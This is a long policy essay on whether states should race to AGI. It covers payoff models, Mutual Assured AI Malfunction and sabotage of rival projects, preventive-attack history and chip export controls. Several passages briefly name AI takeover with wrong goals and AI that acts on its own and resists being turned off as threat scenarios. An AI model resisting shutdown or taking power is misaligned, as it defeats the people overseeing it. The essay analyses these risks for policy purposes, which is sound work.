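At an added risk of 2%, a government should race only if it thinks AGI is more likely than not. At 4%, the expected harm is greater than the expected gain, so the government should never race. The more confident it is that AGI is coming, the weaker the case for racing becomes. Convincing officials that AGI is near is therefore not enough to justify racing.

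Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero and so avoids the question of risk. He defines AGI as a single system that outperforms people in all areas. Few forecasters share his confidence, but if *p* is close to zero, a race only wastes money.

The other inputs matter just as much. If Fearon is right and being first is worth only 20, racing is worthwhile only when *p* is above 0.83, even if it adds no risk. If the rival races in response, and racing then raises the chance of being first by only 0.1 instead of 0.3, an added risk of 1% is enough to cancel the benefit.

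An official who thinks the rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe would use 100 for both. Racing at an added risk of 4% would then be justified whenever *p* was above 0.19. Rating the two outcomes as equally bad is the same as full enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Rendall and colleagues quote the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expresses this view.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the case in the first row. If an American lead makes AGI safer than it would otherwise be, *r* is negative and racing is worthwhile even when AGI is fairly unlikely. Most of his critics agree that AGI may be near but disagree with him about whether *r* is negative.

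### The same assumptions, the opposite conclusion

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that racing is then extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

1. **War.** A rival that expects permanent defeat has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
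2. **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat every army would be the worst possible one to lose control of. A decisive advantage also requires AI to improve so fast that safety methods may not keep up.
3. **Concentrated power.** The few people who controlled such a system could overthrow their own government, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

If the rival can steal the technology by spying, the leader loses its lead, but if the rival cannot steal it, the rival has more reason to attack.

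Aschenbrenner acknowledges much of this, and even expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first. He replies that a Chinese project would carry the same dangers and end in dictatorship, and that a long lead reduces the dangers. But during the two years that such a lead would give the United States to be careful, China would know that it was losing and could still do something about it. As for power at home, he hopes Americans can rely on their constitutional tradition. Supporters of racing can add that a possible coup in Washington is better than a certain dictatorship in Beijing, though that assumes China would win if the United States held back.

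Whether holding back makes sense depends on how a government ranks four outcomes: both states race, neither does, it races alone, or its rival does. Katzke and Futerman think both states would prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate if it can trust the other to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the racers' view that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They then assign a lower value to both sides racing, because of the risks, and to racing alone, because the advantage may not be decisive.

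| Outcome for one state | Katzke and Futerman | The racers' view, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. An inspection system could therefore work even if it were far from perfect. They think inspectors could spot a superintelligence project by its enormous data centres, at least until better algorithms make it possible to use smaller ones.

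Racing is still weakly dominant on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised numbers, although they conclude that it is no longer the dominant strategy. It is exactly as good as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival should race. Their case against racing therefore depends on their further point that each state's choice affects the other's. If racing would certainly make the rival race, its payoff is 1, while the expected payoff of holding back is 3 times the probability that the rival also holds back. Holding back is then better whenever that probability is above one in three.

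A racer can reject this ranking and prefer winning alone to mutual restraint. The trust dilemma then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and Aschenbrenner's worry about cheating returns. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which racing is tempting. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build it instead, and Washington regards any such outcome as a disaster. A government that cares only about its own survival would build it, because the 10% risk from building is lower than the 20% risk from stopping.

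For humanity, though, stopping cuts the overall risk of losing control from 10% to 2%, assuming a Chinese project would carry the same 10% risk. An agreement that made a Chinese project less likely could align the government's interest with humanity's. Once the chance of a Chinese project fell below 10%, even the self-interested government should stop.

### More dangers than one, and a lead that someone has to spend

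Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five separate catastrophes: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual handover of power to AI that does what each user wants. Racers often assume that the main safety problem is technical and that researchers can solve it along the way, but this would prevent only the first. If each catastrophe had an independent 2% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 9.6%, and eliminating the first would reduce it only to 7.8%. Preventing the others would require treaties, laws and institutional changes, which take time that a race does not allow.

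They also argue that racing makes safety research less useful. Many researchers work on tests that show when a system is too dangerous to release, but such a test is little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one arrives. This is a good answer to the racers' point that safety research needs advanced models, because researchers also need time with those models.

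The best reply from supporters of racing is that if China races anyway, most of these dangers will arise whatever the United States does. American restraint would then reduce the risk only slightly and greatly increase the chance of a Chinese victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no government can be certain its rival will race, since rivals respond to what others do and offer them. They do not say what a state with that certainty should do.

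Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of racing differently: the United States could lose the race, start a war, or lose control of AI. The first is a weak argument against racing, because if China is racing, holding back doesn't make a Chinese victory less likely. It does show that racing improves the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it.

Their criticism of Aschenbrenner's plan is stronger. The plan assumes that American leaders would use a lead to make AI safer, but the critics see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence has the right goals. The administration has also let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, which would be strange for a government that believed in a decisive race. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

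A supporter of racing could reply that a lead gives later leaders the option of being careful, even if the present ones don't take it. That is true, but the lead's value for safety is only proportional to the chance that someone will use it to be careful.

Rendall and colleagues also propose that whoever learns how to keep AI under control should share the method, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. Both sides of the argument could accept this. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

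### What a lead is worth if knowledge leaks

Law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that anyone can keep a lead in AI for long. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers in more than 16 million exchanges, then training their own models on them. Even a secretive company shows its rivals what can be done, as OpenAI did with its first reasoning model. The leader may therefore speed up its rivals by going faster. In the invented example, that would shrink the gain of 0.3 but not the added risk.

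They also object to the word "race", because competition in AI has no end point like the moon landing. The only lasting victory would be to destroy or permanently subdue the other side, and they argue that politicians who want that should say so openly. This is a fair challenge to Aschenbrenner, whose plan ends with the losers accepting terms because they have no alternative.

He wants to stop the leaks by locking down the laboratories, and thinks that, with good security, better American algorithms could be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. Arbel and Tokson themselves note that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. They think AI differs because its advances spread through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs. Tighter security could close some of these channels,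 but it would also slow the leader's research.

A second reply is that even a short lead could be enough. Arbel and Tokson expect a follower to catch up soon after its own AI begins to improve itself. This is plausible if progress slows or soon hits a limit. But if improvement keeps accelerating, a follower that stays six months behind can fall further behind in ability, as in the earlier growth model. Leaks therefore weaken the case for a race over ordinary AI much more than the case for a race to start an intelligence explosion.

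### How a false belief about a rival comes true

Kreps, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, argues that uncertainty causes the security dilemma, because governments assume the worst when they cannot tell whether a rival is arming for defence or attack. She thinks AI makes the uncertainty worse, because governments can use satellites to count missile silos but not to track improvements in software.

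A second invented example shows how a false claim that a rival is racing can become true. Each of two states values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 1, and being left behind at 0. A state should then race only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be racing.

1. Neither state is racing, but Washington wrongly puts the chance that China is racing at 60%, so it starts a crash programme.
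2. Beijing had put the chance that the United States was racing at 25%. It thinks a racing government would start such a programme with 90% probability, and a merely cautious one with 20%. On seeing the programme, it raises its estimate to 60%.
3. Beijing starts a crash programme of its own.
4. American analysts discover it and conclude that they were right all along.

Nobody in this example lies or acts irrationally, yet both states end up with 1 instead of 4. The fourth step also makes the mistake hard to detect, because a Chinese programme that began as a response looks much like one that Beijing had always planned. Arbel and Tokson call this kind of belief a "hyperstition", meaning that it comes true because people act on it.

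Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that countries had not yet taken the first step toward racing. Governments were spending relatively little on frontier AI, researchers moved between countries, and companies published many of their best models. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign that China was racing.

Aschenbrenner would answer that AI's progress will by itself alert Beijing, so American restraint could only delay a Chinese effort. The November essay in *Qiushi* suggests that the idea of an intelligence explosion has reached the Party without an American crash programme. But Beijing could understand what AI might do without deciding to race for it. In the example, it understands the stakes from the beginning and holds back until it sees what Washington is doing.

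This happens more easily the worse it would be to be left behind. If that outcome is worth −10 instead of 0, a state should race once it sees more than an 8% chance that its rival is racing. Leaders who believe the winner would gain a decisive advantage will therefore act on much weaker evidence about their rivals than leaders who don't, and a false alarm is much more likely to start a real race.

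## Arguments for and against disrupting a rival's project

A government that expects to lose a race to AGI could try to stop the leader. If the first state with superintelligence can permanently dominate the others, its rivals' best chance to stop it comes before it finishes. Political scientists call an attack made for this reason preventive, because it aims to keep a rival from becoming stronger later rather than to answer an imminent attack.

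War is expensive for both sides, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer. One reason they may not reach it, according to Delaney in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, is that neither can be sure the other will keep its promises. Ukraine, for example, might give up some territory for a ceasefire, but without security guarantees it could not stop Russia from taking a little more a few years later. Superintelligence would make this problem worse. Washington could promise to respect China's sovereignty, but if superintelligence left it with nothing to fear from anyone, it could break that promise with little risk.

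Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge that the probability of a preventive war is low in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four factors they consider: the expected shift in power, how well force would work, the downsides of using it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival will happen anyway. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warns that teaching leaders what AGI might do could make them more willing to attack.

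A little experimental evidence supports this. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran exercises for RAND about how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought that AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have required cutting short the government's normal procedures. However, these beliefs were not randomly assigned, and people who favour aggressive policies may be more inclined to believe in first-mover advantages.

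### When an attack looks worthwhile

Burdette and Demelash's factors can be put into a simple inequality. An attack looks worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the rival's project will give it a decisive advantage if nobody interferes, *q* is the chance that the attack works, *L* is the loss avoided if it does, and *C* is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. All the numbers below are invented.

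| Case | *q* | *L* | *C* | Attack looks worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.5 | 100 | 30 | If *p* is above 0.6 |
| The rival disperses or protects its project | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | Never |
| The rival would retaliate harder | 0.5 | 100 | 60 | Never |
| Success only buys time | 0.5 | 40 | 30 | Never |
| Quiet disruption instead of open force | 0.2 | 100 | 5 | If *p* is above 0.25 |

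A government may be tempted to disrupt a rival's project quietly even when this probably won't work, because it has little to lose by trying. It might therefore try quiet disruption based on beliefs about AGI that would never justify a military strike.

The fourth row shows why the people most certain that AGI is coming may have the least reason to attack. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable in the strong sense should set *p* high, perhaps at 0.95, which is well above the threshold of 0.6. But if someone will build AGI whatever governments do, a successful attack only delays the loss. Even at *p* = 1, that delay would have to be worth more than 60, or three fifths as much as preventing the loss, to justify an attack.

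A delay could be worth that much if the attacker used it to build AGI first, which would make the attack part of a race, or if the shock of the attack led to an agreement. If an agreement can stop AGI, then AGI is inevitable only in the weak sense. The case for attacking is therefore strongest for a government that thinks AGI will probably arrive if nobody interferes, but that interference can prevent it.

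Burdette and Demelash also conclude that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, which would make the leading state the one to worry about most. This may be because a worried government has to guess at *p* in the inequality before anyone has AGI, whereas a state that already has AGI knows what it can do. That state may also be able to use AGI to make an attack more effective and retaliation less damaging.

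### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument about disruption concerns a laggard that attacks the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The name imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. Written out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

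| Premise | Which of the five claims it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build superintelligence, and may do so soon. | Possibility and timing |
| 2. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate every other state, including nuclear powers. | Advantage |
| 3. Some state is trying to get there first, or soon will. | Rival |
| 4. Its rivals will recognise the danger and will not trust its promises. | None, but their leaders must believe the first three premises |
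| 5. The rivals can find the project and disable it at a cost they will accept. | Strong inevitability must be false |
| 6. A state that expects sabotage will hold back or negotiate. | Weak inevitability at most |

The conclusion is that no state will achieve dominance through superintelligence, at least while AI projects remain visible and vulnerable.

The case for disrupting a rival's project may not depend on the second premise's claim that the winner would gain an advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that a state could also lose control of its superintelligence, which would threaten even its allies. A government that expects this has a reason to stop a rival's project even if the winner would gain nothing. But it has the same reason to stop its own project, so two governments that both feared losing control should find it easier to agree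 to stop.

The second premise is also open to the objection that AGI would not give a state an immediate advantage. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the state would still have to turn AGI into wealth and power, and do so more cheaply than by other means. If that takes years, rivals can see how it goes before deciding whether to act. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the advantage to come much faster, because a state with superhuman scientists could develop and field new weapons before anyone else.

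Critics disagree about whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the two. The prediction is that threats or acts of sabotage will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together, each aware that the other could disrupt its project. The recommendation could be bad advice even if the prediction came true, for instance if the sabotage led to a nuclear war.

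Delaney gives probabilities for the prediction, assuming the United States is in the lead. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone gets superintelligence. One reason for doubt is that many influential people in China don't think language models will lead to superintelligence, so a breakthrough could catch them unprepared. If China expects disempowerment, he sees a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If the attacks cause that delay, he sees a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

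The product is about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But by his definition, meeting the second condition already means a delay of that length, so his figures imply a chance of at least 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States then also backs down. In the remaining 17%, China does serious damage and the United States fights on or keeps racing, and these cases are the most likely to end in a major war.

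Advocates of MAIM have to explain why it would deter a determined government. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose a state values success at 100, the project costs 5, and sabotage destroys the project but does no other harm. It should then go ahead unless the chance of sabotage is above 95%. David Abecassis likewise argues that the expected damage would not deter a state set on racing.

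Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that wanted to continue developing it would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. Rivals could also reserve their harshest threats for the most dangerous ways of developing AI, to push developers towards safer ones. This defence is reasonable, but it means that MAIM would slow a race and no longer guarantee that no state becomes dominant.

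### Whether a rival could tell in time

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who is responsible, and enough of the victim's weapons would survive to destroy the attacker. They find none of these conditions clearly present in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because the sabotage comes before the rival has superintelligence and works even if nobody can prove who did it. This resolves the objections about attribution and surviving a first strike, but not the one about visibility, because a government that plans to act early still has to know when to act.

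In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to AI progress because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because it needed much less infrastructure than they expected. Arnold also describes the opposite mistake, in which American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing to superintelligence when it is only preparing a national cloud service.

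An AI company's progress can be hard to measure even with the company's help. METR worked inside Anthropic and still could not say precisely how much AI progress there had sped up. A foreign intelligence service might steal documents that METR never saw, but it would also have to allow for secrecy and deception.

Such uncertainty can lead to mistaken attacks. Suppose a government first thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is close to a decisive advantage. It then sees a warning sign that is four times as likely if the rival is close as if it isn't, which raises the estimate to 31%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 64%. That is above the threshold of 0.6, so an attack now looks worthwhile, but 36% of attacks on such evidence would hit a project that was no threat.

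Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, without MAIM too. They add that MAIM includes remedies, such as inspecting data centres and verifying where chips are. They are right about the problem, but governments would have to set up the remedies before a crisis, while trust is low. A government that threatens sabotage first may make its rival less willing to admit inspectors.

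Timing makes the problem harder. Abecassis argues that once AI improves itself without human help, it could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. Either way, the warning might come late. In the explosive case of the growth model described earlier, a small lead looked unremarkable for years and then grew enormously within months. A follower that waited for an unmistakable gap would have had only months to act.

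Fear of missing that moment could push both sides to act early. Arnold describes a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack if it looks close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack first. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a huge first-mover advantage would lead each side to deploy an unfinished and unsafe AGI to keep the other from doing so first. The threat of sabotage could give the leader another reason to finish quickly and in secret.

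### Where the line would be

Deterrence also requires each side to know roughly what it must not do. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI has no equivalent of a nuclear launch. The United States could move towards superintelligence in many small steps, none of them alarming enough to make China risk a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research and development, which they call an intelligence recursion. They reject "AGI", a term much of the debate about racing depends on, as too vague a red line to shape anyone's expectations. Their own line is clearer, but developers would approach it gradually. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research under human supervision. Beijing would have to decide whether to act when that share reached 60%, when it reached 90%, or only when humans no longer supervised the work, and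 it would be relying on the company's own ratings.

They also argue that a vague line can deter. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down its aircraft, but the possibility makes it more careful. In both examples, though, the act is hostile from the start, whereas a company could accidentally cross a vague line in AI research by slightly expanding its usual work.

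Hendrycks and Khoja say that, as a last resort, mild sabotage can show a rival which actions will not be tolerated. This works only if the rival notices the sabotage, guesses who did it and understands why, so attribution matters whenever sabotage is meant as a warning.

### Dispersal and nuclear retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney note that an attack could also fail if developers train models underground or across many sites, or rebuild whatever the attacker destroys. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily, and that protecting them would take time and money that a racing state can't spare.

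That is probably true today but may not stay true, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a training run needs. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM only has to prevent a dangerous bid for superintelligence for some years, until states can set up something more stable, so temporary vulnerability might be enough. The falling need for chips also gives a worried government a reason to attack while it still can.

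MAIM's supporters and some of its critics disagree about how to build data centres. Delaney says that anyone who favours MAIM should want them in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and without the very best security, so that rivals can see what is going on. Burdette and Demelash recommend data centres that are dispersed, hardened and redundant, so that an attack is less likely to be worthwhile. But remote, visible sites give rivals less reason to hold back from attacking, and a rival that sees another state begin to harden its sites has an incentive to strike before the work is complete.

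The risk of nuclear retaliation is the most serious obstacle to disrupting a rival's project. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to choose differently if they believe their state's survival is at stake. They also expect the world to come to see a bid for superintelligence as the real act of aggression. Norms can change that much, but neither the US nor China has said it regards training an AI model as an act of war.

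Nuclear weapons also reduce the motive to attack. If Fearon is right that a nuclear power could still deter a state with AGI, China could let the United States build AGI first and survive. A preventive attack makes sense only for a state that thinks its own nuclear weapons will protect it from retaliation now but will be useless once its rival has superintelligence. A state could believe both, but it would have to be very confident about a technology that nobody has seen.

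Delaney agrees with Hendrycks and Khoja that Russia might have a stronger motive than China, because it has a large nuclear arsenal but little prospect of catching up in AI. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not remove this danger unless it also reassured Moscow. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes dropping threats of preventive war altogether and relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. That would avoid the risk of a mistaken attack but would leave states with less protection against one that cheats.

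### China in the 1960s and Iraq in 1981

Hendrycks and colleagues cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme. President Kennedy saw a nuclear-armed China as a grave danger. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out Khrushchev about stopping the programme or tolerating American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. The following year Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the military balance too little to justify an attack, and that the Americans might not know where all the facilities were.

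In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later. The bomb used enriched uranium, but American analysts had expected plutonium, so an attack based on their understanding of the programme might have missed the most important facilities.

American officials were almost certain that China would get the bomb, but they came to think they could tolerate it. Leaders who accept the advantage claim could not take the same reassurance. The case shows that a government can resist a motive for preventive action, and that its restraint may depend on believing the stakes are limited.

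On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed would produce plutonium for bombs. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not strike back.

Historians dispute what the attack achieved. Its defenders argue that without it, Saddam Hussein might have had nuclear weapons when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making bombs and that inspections would have made it hard to misuse unnoticed. On her account, Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the attack but afterwards set up a large, secret one based on enriched uranium. That programme ended only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed.

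Both sides may be partly right, because the attack closed one route to a bomb and drove Iraq to try another. An attack can destroy its target without preventing much of the loss it was meant to avoid. Something similar could happen in AI if an attack on a company's data centre persuaded its government to start a secret national project.

Hendrycks and Khoja prefer a more recent comparison, American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, and the United States chose not to attack China even before China had them. No state has launched a preventive attack on a great power that could answer with nuclear weapons. States have begun to treat data centres as targets. Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already in a conflict with the United States.

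### Chip export controls

The United States already openly disrupts Chinese AI by restricting the sale of advanced chips. These controls, which began in October 2022, carry much less risk of war than sabotage does. Their *C* in the inequality is therefore low, so an official who thinks AGI is unlikely can still support them.

Their stated purpose does not mention AGI. The most recent rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), aims to stop companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes from using American chips to train "advanced SI models". "SI" means AI here, as in other federal documents since September. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, says it is worried about better weapons, cyber-espionage, stolen algorithms and disinformation. A narrow military AI could contribute to all of these. The Associated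 Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes the wider aim as keeping an edge over China in AI.

The controls have not become steadily tighter. In January 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials stopped presuming that they would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China and began to decide case by case. In November they tightened the rules again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates the new rule's entry into force to 19 November. Its main changes are:

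- **Remote access.** Chip exports to a data centre anywhere in the world now require a licence if the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.
- **Diversion.** Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also require a licence, because officials see a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
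- **Manufacturing.** Chip designers in restricted countries have fewer ways to get foreign factories to make advanced chips for them.

The bureau also formally withdrew the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that nobody had enforced. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule.

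Officials wrote it to close a large loophole. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best chips, but they could rent them in Southeast Asia. The Associated Press reports that one firm offering such access, Megaspeed of Singapore, is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore has investigated the firm over possible false declarations, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to the firm's former head. Treasury Secretary Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, so even this mild form of disruption carries diplomatic risk.

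How far the controls slow China depends partly on how fast AI is advancing. If a shortage leaves Chinese developers with 1/*F* of the chips they would otherwise have, and effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year, the shortage sets them back by

log(*F*) / log(*G*)

years. On Epoch AI's estimates, *G* was about 11. Having half as many chips then costs about three and a half months, and having a tenth as many costs just under a year. This assumes that Chinese algorithms improve at the same pace, which is generous, since researchers need chips for experiments too.

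The controls could hurt China much more in an intelligence explosion. Once AI does most of the research, a country's chip supply determines how many AI researchers it can run. Delaney notes that China might then be unable to compete even if it had the same models as the United States. The controls therefore matter most if the advantage claim is true, although officials justify them on other grounds.

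Direct evidence is hard to interpret because nobody can observe what China would have built without the controls. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked near the top of the field this year, so the controls have not kept Chinese companies far behind. Clever algorithms may have made up for missing chips, as DeepSeek's R1 suggests, or Chinese companies may have got the chips anyway, as the Megaspeed case suggests. Stricter enforcement would achieve little in the first case but could achieve a great deal in the second. The November rule may help show which explanation is correct, though not soon, because data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence and a new model takes months to train.

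## Planning that does not assume an answer

Officials can support chip controls whether or not they expect AGI. Some analysts want a whole strategy like that, one that does tolerably well whichever of the five claims turn out to be true. Planners call such a strategy robust. It usually relies on hedging, which means committing some resources now to limit the loss if one's best guess is wrong.

The Dispatch argues that policymakers should take precautions against the worst outcomes even though nobody knows whether AGI is possible. A workshop report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. As a cheap first step, RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* calls on the president of the European Commission to commission a report on preparing for AGI. RAND Europe considers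 it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier.

### Five problems without a date

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the best 1% of humans. Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on emerging risks, did not predict when this would happen. Drawing on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, he described five problems that AGI might cause:

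1. **Wonder weapons.** One state might suddenly gain a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that also disables the enemy's means of answering in kind.
2. **Systemic shifts.** AGI might alter the balance of power more broadly, for instance by favouring forces that hide over forces that search.
3. **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might guide amateurs through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
4. **Artificial entities.** AGI might act on its own and resist attempts to turn it off.
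5. **Instability.** The pursuit of AGI might itself lead to war.

Only the wonder weapon scenario depends on the advantage claim. On systemic shifts, Mitre cites historical evidence that adopting a military technology well matters more than inventing it. Instability could arise even if AGI is impossible, because leaders act on what they believe about AGI and about their rivals.

Mitre offers the list as a rubric for judging strategies. A crash programme might keep an enemy from getting a wonder weapon first but would probably increase instability. Releasing models widely would help a country's firms and armed forces adopt them but would also help amateurs. In a later talk, summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he warned that easing one problem could worsen another. The rubric helps identify these conflicts but gives no way to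 settle them.

Mitre's recommendations are modest. He wants national security officials to understand the technology, since companies rather than governments are developing it. He wants the armed forces to experiment with it on suitable networks and look for possible wonder weapons. He wants plans ready for contingencies such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. RAND's exercises on the arrival of AGI help with this kind of planning. Predd and colleagues designed each scenario as both a crisis to manage and a signpost on the way to transformative AI.

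Signposts are useful because there may be no clear moment when AGI arrives. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable" and expect advanced AI to transform economies and armed forces whether or not anyone has crossed it. A plan that takes effect only when officials agree that AGI exists might therefore never take effect.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, assumes AGI for the sake of argument instead of forecasting it, and examines how Washington or Beijing might then gain or lose power and influence. This separates the question of who would benefit from the question of when AGI might arrive, so even a planner who thinks it is 20 years away can use the analysis. But a ministry cannot work out from it how much to spend now, because that depends on how likely AGI is and when it might come.

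### AI as normal technology

Hedging also suits people who doubt that AGI will be decisive. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is more like electricity and the internet than a separate, superintelligent species. They do not mean that its effects will be small. In slides of the same title, Narayanan expects those effects to unfold "over decades".

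People and organisations change more slowly than technology. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and working methods around them, which took decades. AI might find a promising drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trials would still take years.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI becomes decisive at some level of intelligence. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes capability from power, and attributes human power to the use of tools rather than raw intelligence. If so, a state with a more intelligent model still needs factories, trained people and access to the world before it can dominate anyone. This argument is close to Bauschard's objection to Amodei, and it conflicts with the idea that superintelligence could quickly produce whatever its owner lacked.

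They favour resilience, the ability to withstand shocks and adapt, over nonproliferation, which would keep powerful AI in few hands. Nonproliferation concentrates power and creates single points of failure. For example, if only two companies held a dangerous model and a thief copied it, a society that had relied on their secrecy would have few other defences. Building resilience does not require predicting which danger will come first.

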